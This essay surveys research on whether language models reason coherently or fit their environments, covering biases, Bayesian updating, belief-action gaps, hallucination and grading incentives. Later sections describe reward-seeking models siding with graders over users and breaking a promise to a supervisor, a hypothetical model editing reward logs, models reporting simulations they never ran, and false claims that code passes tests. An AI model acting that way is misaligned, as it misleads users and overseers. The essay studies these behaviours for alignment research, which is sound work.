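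Larger networks are also better at retaining what they learn about rare tasks. In one experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little each time it appeared, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed the networks only slightly, and they retained what they had learned about the rare task until it appeared again. The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

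If this account is right, making a model larger shifts the effect of task frequency to rarer and harder tasks but does not remove it. The results for o1-preview look similar, since its gaps returned on harder versions of the tasks, but it was trained differently from earlier models and may not have been larger. The account also supports judging small models by ecological fit. If the training text is the reference environment, a small model makes the best use of its limited capacity by ignoring rare tasks. A user who needs a rare task done would judge the model against a different environment.

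### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

Biases do not all change in the same direction as models improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Pietro Bini and three co-authors compared twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. From each family they chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. The paper dates from January 2026, but its best models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) are now obsolete.

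Each model answered each of 16 questions from psychology experiments 100 times. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as estimating a probability from a base rate, and six concerned preferences. The larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. The larger and newer models also gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

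One of the preference questions comes from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. People imagine having received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. They then imagine having received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases the sure option leaves them with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first case and gamble in the second, which is inconsistent if they care only about how much money they end up with.

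The researchers count a model's answers as rational only if it takes the sure option in both cases, which is stricter than coherence requires. They classify gambling both times as "other", but someone who likes risk could consistently make that choice. A fall in the share of "rational" answers could therefore come partly from a change in attitude to risk. The rise in human-like answers is better evidence of incoherence, at least on this question.

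The researchers conjecture that the two kinds of answer diverge because of how developers train models. More data and computing power help a model find statistical facts, which improves its beliefs. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people like, so the model may also pick up their preferences. This is plausible, since a program can check a probability calculation but not whether a model ought to like gambling.

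Memory is another possible explanation. The questions are famous, and a larger model may be better at recalling both the correct answer to a probability puzzle and the usual human answer to a choice between gambles. For beliefs, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also tested forecasts of newly generated numbers. Each number depended partly on the one before:

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\,x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

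The constant μ was zero, εₜ was random noise, and ρ measured how strongly one value carried over to the next. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20. People tend to forecast as though ρ were higher than it is, and so did the smaller models. The three large models tested were close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead, but they also forecast as though ρ were higher when forecasting five steps ahead.

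Attempts to correct the models provide some evidence that they copy human errors. Telling them to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs. The researchers also gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about risky choice, this lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20. As in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study of loss aversion, describing a human bias in the prompt made models more likely to show it.

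The trend towards human preferences may not have continued, since the newer models in Kraishan's tests showed neither the human framing effect nor loss aversion. Those tests used different questions, so they can't show when the trend changed or whether it reversed on the original six questions.

### What longer reasoning improves

Reasoning helps most when a calculation leads to the answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in an invented scientific setting called ProteinWorld. A model chose from six experiments to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the starting probability of each class and enough information to calculate how likely each experimental result was, so Bayes' rule determined the correct probabilities after every result.

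With reasoning switched off, all five open models tested deviated far from those probabilities. They then chose worse experiments and gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. The models' remaining calculation mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and required a simulation. The models identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program. This supports McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that running code could make up for weaknesses in text generation.

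Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help when there is nothing to calculate, as with the anchoring questions. A model setting a marketing budget has no equivalent of Bayes' rule to apply, and extra reasoning may only produce more arguments for a number near the anchor. Kraishan had more success with a one-line instruction to restate the anchor before answering, which lowered anchoring on all five questions, although five are too few for a statistically significant result. The difference between questions with and without a calculation could also explain why beliefs improved before preferences did.

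Models that calculate well can still be inconsistent between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site, and checked the answers for Dutch books. When each question was in a separate chat, the answers were incoherent more than half the time for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When related questions were in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in 3 of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Andrews and Sarkar had seen a similar improvement with gpt-oss-120B.

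### Whether a stated belief explains a decision

A model's stated probabilities can satisfy every axiom and still have no bearing on its decisions. A model used for diagnosis might give a patient a 30% chance of heart disease and then base its diagnosis on something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests for this mismatch that don't require knowing the model's goals.

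The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient that the model used in its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, diagnoses half of them as ill and clears the rest. If 50% of the first group turn out to be ill and only 10% of the second, the model's decisions contained information that its 30% left out. Writing θ for whether the patient is ill, p for the stated probability and a for the action, the condition is:

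$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p)$$

A model that states random numbers and acts at random would meet this condition, so Yamin and colleagues also test for monotonicity. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They prove that a model that passes both tests behaves the same as some decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs and acts on them rationally, apart from some randomness in the choices. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated liar could pass.

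Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on four diagnostic tasks. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so neither could influence the other.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of sufficient information. To measure how much information was missing, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the model's stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second predictor. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. On heart disease, the reductions were larger than these averages, at 10% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. The models did better on monotonicity, and the only clear violation was by Llama on the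 causes of fever.

They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another by asking for the chance of illness with and without an extra fact about the patient. The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical model, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Coherence among beliefs and coherence between beliefs and actions are therefore different properties, and one can improve without the other.

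### One number behind sixteen answers

A model can fail the sufficiency test even if it states and acts on the same belief. For example, a model whose other answers point to a 34% chance might write "30%", and its decisions could then reflect the extra four points. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating every answer as an imperfect measure of one underlying number, z, and testing whether the z inferred from some of a model's answers predicts the others.

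They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision.

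For each decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a "yes" depends on z in this way:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The condition on β means a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely. Together, α and β determine the value of z at which the model says "yes" half the time, and a larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. Suppose this threshold is 20% and the inferred belief is 30%. With β = 1 the model says "yes" 63% of the time, and with β = 10 it does so 99.5% of the time. Weak models behaved more like the first case, with noisy choices that only loosely followed the inferred belief, while strong models were closer to the second.

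Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the probability answers and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and it was much lower for weak models. Using two underlying numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

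For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is more favourable to stated probabilities than Yamin and colleagues' results, but the two studies measure different things. A stated probability can predict a model's decision very well and still omit something the model used.

High concordance doesn't require consistent decisions either, because α and β can differ for each prompt. A model that accepted a bet only at 60% but acted on an equivalent instruction at 20% would still be highly predictable. Smolin and Wilder therefore gave the models the same decision in three forms. In one set, they told the model to say "yes" if the probability was above 20%, told it that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The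 bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, so its threshold is also 20%.

Weaker models used different thresholds for the three forms and often required a higher probability before betting. These differences were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two strongest models in the study. When the researchers used the same α and β for every form of the question, predictions for the strongest models remained accurate even in a domain left out of the fitting. This is good evidence that those models are consistent when a prompt states the stakes in numbers, but it doesn't show that they are unaffected by framing in words, such as a survival rate in place of a death rate. Kraishan's questions come closer to testing that kind of framing.

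The inferred number also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same facts in different conversations, which may be one reason Filbry and colleagues found so many contradictions between chats.

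### Description or norm

Smolin and Wilder's results strongly support describing capable models as coherent. They refer to interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs if treating it as rational and as holding those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. On this view, the weakest models may have no beliefs, rather than irrational ones, because their answers may have too little in common for any belief to explain them. Smolin and Wilder suggest instead that some of these models do hold degrees of belief but don't convert them consistently into probabilities.

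A rise in coherence with capability does not show that models ought to be coherent. The pattern appears in more than one study. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic axioms less often than smaller ones. But developers mostly train models to predict text and give good answers, and perfectly accurate beliefs are automatically coherent, so coherence could be a by-product of accuracy. Someone who judges models by ecological fit can accept all these results and say that better models are more coherent because they fit the world better.

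Coherence can be worth checking even if it is a by-product. If capable models usually act on one belief, a contradiction is a useful sign that something has gone wrong, and users can rely on a stated probability to anticipate what a model will do. These practical reasons to want coherence don't depend on treating the axioms as the definition of rationality. Experiments could test whether coherence has value of its own by training models only for coherence, then measuring their accuracy on separate questions. Potash's and Joy's results suggest caution, since forcing answers to agree sometimes made them worse.

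Capable models can also be coherent and wrong in a way that costs them money. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model would succeed half the time. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. Every model's decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given its own estimates, but the estimates were all too high. A model that expects to succeed 80% of the time expects to earn 60 cents per contract, but if it accepts them all, it will earn nothing on average.

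Experience helped some models more than others. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as often as before. But Claude's stated chance of success fell relatively little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong aversion to risk, which would make its decisions consistent with its estimates. Alternatively, its failures may have affected its decisions without being fully reflected in the probability it stated. Yamin and colleagues' first test checks for this kind of gap.

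More capable models were not reliably less overconfident. In a separate test on 1,140 programming tasks, newer and larger Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On longer software tasks, the reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting whether they would succeed, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

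## Which environment a model should fit

Overconfidence costs a model money when it has to pay for its failures, as in Barkan and colleagues' programming contracts. When failures carry no penalty, the same overconfidence does no harm and may even raise a score. We therefore have to name the environment before we can say whether a model is well adapted to it. A language model has at least three candidate environments: the text it learned from, the rewards and tests that shaped it in post-training, and the conditions in which people use it.

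The same error may fit one environment and not another. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. A coherence test would catch this one without anyone looking up the date, because at most one of the three answers could be right. To judge it by ecological fit, we have to consider each environment separately.

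### The training text

When a text contains the words "her birthday is", a date nearly always follows. If a model has no information about which date, its pretraining penalty is lowest when it spreads its probability evenly over all 365. Treating the date as a single token, that penalty is ln 365, or 5.90. If the model put half its probability on "I don't know", the penalty would rise to 6.59, because people who write that sentence usually know the date. The well-fitted model's probabilities therefore reflect complete ignorance of the date. False confidence appears only when the software picks one date at random and prints it as a statement.

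Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its text well has to make such errors, even if the text contains no mistakes. Their proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear only once in the notes. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will produce statements like these too, and it will have to invent the dates. The proof gives a minimum error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

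$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, at least 18% of the model's statements would be false. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would imitate the text poorly.

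The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and it holds for any method of matching the distribution of text, not just predicting one word at a time. This supports McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that next-word prediction may not be the specific cause of the errors they found.

The invented birthday can still count as a mistake under fit to the text if we compare the statement itself, rather than the model's probabilities, with the text. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By this definition the invented date is an error, even though the probabilities that led to it fit the text well. But the definition ignores whether a statement is true, so if Wikipedia had someone's birthday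 wrong, a model would be correct to repeat the wrong date and would be hallucinating if it gave the real one.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) examines how text can differ from the world it describes. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler had used "metacognitive myopia" to describe how people use the information in front of them fairly accurately but pay almost no attention to where it came from or whether it is valid. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models have the same weakness because they lack monitoring (checking whether information is sound) and control (correcting for it when it isn't).

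One consequence is that the text leaves out most people who didn't know the answer. On a programming forum, people who can solve a problem post a solution, and people who can't usually post nothing. The text therefore shows how common each answer is among people who answered, but not how many readers had no answer. This makes little difference for a common question. For a rare one, a model may learn from a few confident replies that such questions get confident replies, and invent a function that doesn't exist. Birthdays have the same problem, because people rarely publish something just to say they don't know when someone was born.

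Repetition also distorts the sample. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original content. A claim that a hundred websites copied from one report will influence a model far more than a claim that appears in a single article, even though each claim rests on one report. They also cite findings that models associated "he" with jobs such as doctor three to six times as readily as "she", a bigger gap than employment statistics show.

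An accurate reading of the text can even produce contradictory advice. In an example adapted from Fiedler, a governing party gets twice as much coverage as the opposition because its policies affect everyone. Suppose there are 200 assessments of the governing party and 100 of the opposition, and half of each are favourable. The text then contains 100 favourable assessments of the governing party and 50 of the opposition, and the same numbers of unfavourable ones. A model that judges by these counts would make the governing party look better to a user who asks about advantages and worse to a user who asks about disadvantages, although the share of favourable assessments is the same for both parties.

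The recognition heuristic relies on the same kind of uneven coverage. Coverage is a good clue to a city's size but a bad one to a party's merits, because parties get coverage for holding power. So a model's reliance on frequency can be ecologically rational for one question and not for another, and we can't tell from the text alone which questions it suits.

Scholten and colleagues offer a theory with mostly hypothetical examples rather than an experiment, and they probably overstate how poorly models distinguish between their sources. Pretraining rewards a model for tracking who is writing, because a medical journal and a conspiracy forum will continue the same sentence differently. Treating the journal as more reliable isn't rewarded until post-training, if at all. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model output.

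### Grading that makes guessing pay

Post-training could also teach a model to say when it doesn't know a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even if the guess is a random birthday with a 1/365 chance of being right.

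Now suppose a wrong answer costs t points, and the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is:

$$p\times 1 - (1-p)\times t$$

Saying "I don't know" still scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if this is positive. Rearranging gives the confidence threshold:

$$p > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

The table shows the threshold for several penalties, along with the expected score for a model that is 40% sure of a date and for one that picks a date at random.

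| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score if 40% sure | Expected score for a random date |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Any above 0% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −8.97 |

A penalty of more than 1/364 of a point would be enough to discourage guessing a birthday at random, but discouraging partly informed guesses takes a much larger penalty.

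The grading rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right. With no penalty for wrong answers, the guesser wins 70 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score drops to 40 and the other model wins with 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Judged by fit to this environment, DeepSeek was right to guess.

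This doesn't show that the benchmarks caused the guess. Benchmarks measure finished models, and developers can train with a different scoring rule from the one on the leaderboard. Their wish to rank highly plausibly links the two, but its effect is hard to measure from outside. Kalai and colleagues also cite several post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations. There is better evidence that post-training can make a model fit the text less well. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

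They propose stating the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points. Some human exams, including older versions of the SAT, have worked in a similar way. However, penalties only remove the incentive to guess. A model that is 80% confident but right half the time will still answer under the three-point rule, and will lose an average of one point per question. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, so better grading would have to come with better calibration.

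### Adapting to the grader

A model can learn to guess because training strengthened the habit, without knowing that it is being graded. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that guesses from habit would invent a birthday under any scoring rule, whereas a reward-seeker would invent one if it believed mistakes carried no penalty and admit ignorance if it believed it would lose nine points for a mistake.

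When the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that is trying to help the user. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their grader was described as preferring, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

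The design needs users to have the opposite preference because, in early trials, models told about only one party's taste often assumed that the others shared it. A change of style could then have been an attempt to please any of them. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

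They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 (since replaced) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and the company's leaders. In documents where users and leaders conflicted with each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. When it learned the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents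 affected it mainly by making it more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

These results cover one series of models on coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The trend may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible if only some kinds of reinforcement learning produce reward-seeking.

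The variety of the training tasks might explain the difference. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that presents a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all use one task, a trick specific to that task has 10,000 chances to develop. If they are split evenly among 1,000 tasks, each task-specific trick has only ten chances, while a strategy that works on every task still has 10,000.

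In the post's model, this happens if thinking about the grader improves performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Reward-seeking can then win even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. The post warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that each attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in training, which could help researchers test this kind of argument. One weakness of the argument is that other skills carry over to new tasks too. As a reader commented, arithmetic probably does, and trying to understand what the user wants should as well. Varied training would favour reward-seeking over a sincere effort to help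 only when what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants.

Graders and users disagree often enough that the choice of environment matters. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes, test environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether a model completed its task. Completing the task therefore earns a reward even when a person watching would have disapproved.

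A trait can also spread in training without being an adaptation to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports simulations in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait tended to accompany good actions. That trait became more common too. The researchers could predict its rise with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. Gould and Lewontin's warning against treating every trait as an adaptation therefore applies to trained models as well. If confident language tends to accompany correct answers, a model could come to sound confident about birthdays even if no grader rewarded confidence.

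### The conditions of use

Gigerenzer judges a strategy's rationality by the environment where someone uses it, so a model that answers the public's questions should, it seems, fit the environment of those questions. People who ask for a birthday want the correct date, not a reproduction of the distribution of web text or a higher place on a leaderboard. On this view, a model can be criticised even if it is well adapted to its training, much as biologists trace human backache to a body adapted to an earlier way of walking. The criticism also predicts that the model will do worse as the conditions of use move away from those of training.

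Reward-seeking, for example, succeeds in training because there is a grader whose preferences the model can discover. Højmark and colleagues point out that where there is no grader, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers intended, and where the grader is flawed, the model will pursue what looks right over what is right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a related case, a model that wants a high reward figure in its log files. If the best way to get one is to pass the tests, training reinforces this motive, because passing also raises the reward used in training. If the model later gets a chance to edit the log files directly, the same motive will lead it to do that instead. A model can therefore be well adapted to training and still behave in either way afterwards.

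But people use models in many environments, and the best response to a question about someone's birthday depends on the environment. In a pub quiz without penalties, a wrong guess loses no points, so a player would want the model to guess. On a hospital form, a wrong date of birth could attach a test result to the wrong patient. The threshold formula applies to both, with t at zero for the quiz and very high for the hospital. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They therefore want each test question to include its own threshold. A model that can follow any stated threshold doesn't have to be adapted to one average environment, and users can choose the threshold that suits their situation.

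In the birthday example, the user set a rough confidence threshold with the words "if you know". They gave no number, but the threshold can't have been zero. Judged by the conditions of use, DeepSeek's answers were therefore errors, though they may have suited both its training text and the tests on which developers compete. Because the user specified these conditions before the model answered, this judgment also avoids the objection that an ecological account can excuse anything.

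Facts about an environment aren't enough to decide whether a model has failed. An environment determines how often each question comes up and what follows from each answer, but not which consequences count as success. For example, users who can't check a birthday may be happier with a date than with an admission of ignorance. A model that gave them dates would then get good ratings, and if success meant satisfied users, it would be well adapted to the conditions of use. To call it a failure, we have to judge that users want the true date, or an honest admission, more than they want to feel satisfied. An ecological account can't supply that judgment about people's interests.

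The ecological standard also has to borrow from the other standards of good reasoning. Whether the date was right is a question of correspondence. The threshold came from multiplying probabilities by points, which is the expected-utility method that Gigerenzer confines to small worlds. An exam with published penalties is a small world, so the method applies there. In the hospital, nobody knows exactly how much harm a wrong date would do, and a simple rule, such as giving no date without a source, might work better than a calculated threshold. An ecological researcher could test the rule against the threshold on real forms, but someone would first have to decide how many blank forms are as bad as one wrong date.

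## What the choice of standard means for alignment

As models take on more work that people can't easily check, the choice between coherence and ecological fit starts to matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. For example, no one can yet check a forecast for 2040, and few people can check a move by a chess program that plays better than any human.

### Checking answers that nobody can mark

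In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a way to test a system without knowing the right answers. The tester asks questions whose right answers must be related in a known way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

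Their clearest results came from Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays at a superhuman level and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Yet in 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move. Eight times as much search reduced failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. An amateur who would lose every game to Leela can spot these blunders by comparing two boards.

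Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules of probability. They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the profit in dollars, against a market maker who risks a subsidy of $1, is:

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

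The forecaster's loss is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten percentage points, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%. But the first pair costs the forecaster one cent and the second nearly six, because an error of a few points matters more when an event is almost certain or almost impossible.

Among forecasters built on 2024 models, those with fewer consistency violations also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were nearly uninformative. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks it was designed to pass, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Potash and Joy had similar trouble when they forced answers to agree. A developer who rewards a model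 for passing consistency checks may therefore no longer be able to use them as a warning, because the model adapts to them as part of its environment.

Newer work applies the idea to people's preferences. A shopping assistant might ask a language model how much its user would pay for various items. If the model estimates $50 for one lamp and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the user would pay $20 to exchange the second lamp for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that models' answers to such questions are too inconsistent for a single utility function to summarise. An assistant that uses these answers to choose a purchase could choose differently depending on which questions it asks.

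Consistency checks cannot catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that gives every patient the same bad advice. Fluri and colleagues suggest that these checks might also expose lies, on the assumption that the truth is easier to tell consistently. That assumption becomes less safe as models get better at lying consistently. Overseers still need outside evidence, such as what happened to the patients.

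### Lies, errors and changes of mind

Suppose a model tells its user that a program passes all its tests when the program fails some of them. Whether the model lied depends on what it believed when it wrote the sentence. Smolin and Wilder point out that definitions of deception presuppose beliefs, so someone who accuses a model of deception has to show that it had a belief that its statement contradicted.

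When a model claims that its program works, a contradictory answer from another conversation is weak evidence that it lied. The model may have reached different beliefs in the two conversations, as Gemma and DeepSeek did when they reasoned about the same case several times. It would be better to branch the original conversation, with everything the model had read still in context, and ask whether it would release the program or bet that the tests pass. If it refuses both, the claim of success looks like a lie. This method suits the most capable models, whose varied answers mostly follow one underlying belief. The weakest models may not have a stable enough belief for a false claim to count as a lie.

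Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside a model to find out what it believes. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read a model's internal state exactly. They can train a probe, a small separate program that receives part of that state, but not the prompt, and predicts whether the model treats a sentence as true.

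A probe may pick up something other than belief, such as how familiar a sentence sounds. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on subjects the model knows about. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for medicine. And the model should use it in deciding what to write. The coherence requirement is essential because a probe that responds to familiarity could mark "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same way. But the accuracy requirement is about correspondence, and the use requirement is about what the representation does for the model.

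One could also define deception without referring to beliefs, as any output that training reinforced because it misled someone. Under this ecological definition, the false report about the tests is deceptive if graders rewarded reports of success without running the program. The definition directs attention to the grader, which is often what a developer needs to fix. However, it does not distinguish a model that knows the tests failed from one that never ran them. The difference matters to an overseer because only the first model could have given the right answer by being honest.

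### Coherent preferences

Beliefs tell us what a model might do only in combination with what it wants. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for wants by giving 23 language models, all now old, choices between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then gave each outcome x a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μₓ, with variance σₓ². The predicted chance of choosing x over y is:

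$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{where} \quad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here d is the difference between the means in standardised units, and Φ converts it into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if choices were made by coin flip. Larger models also gave gambles values closer to the average value of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

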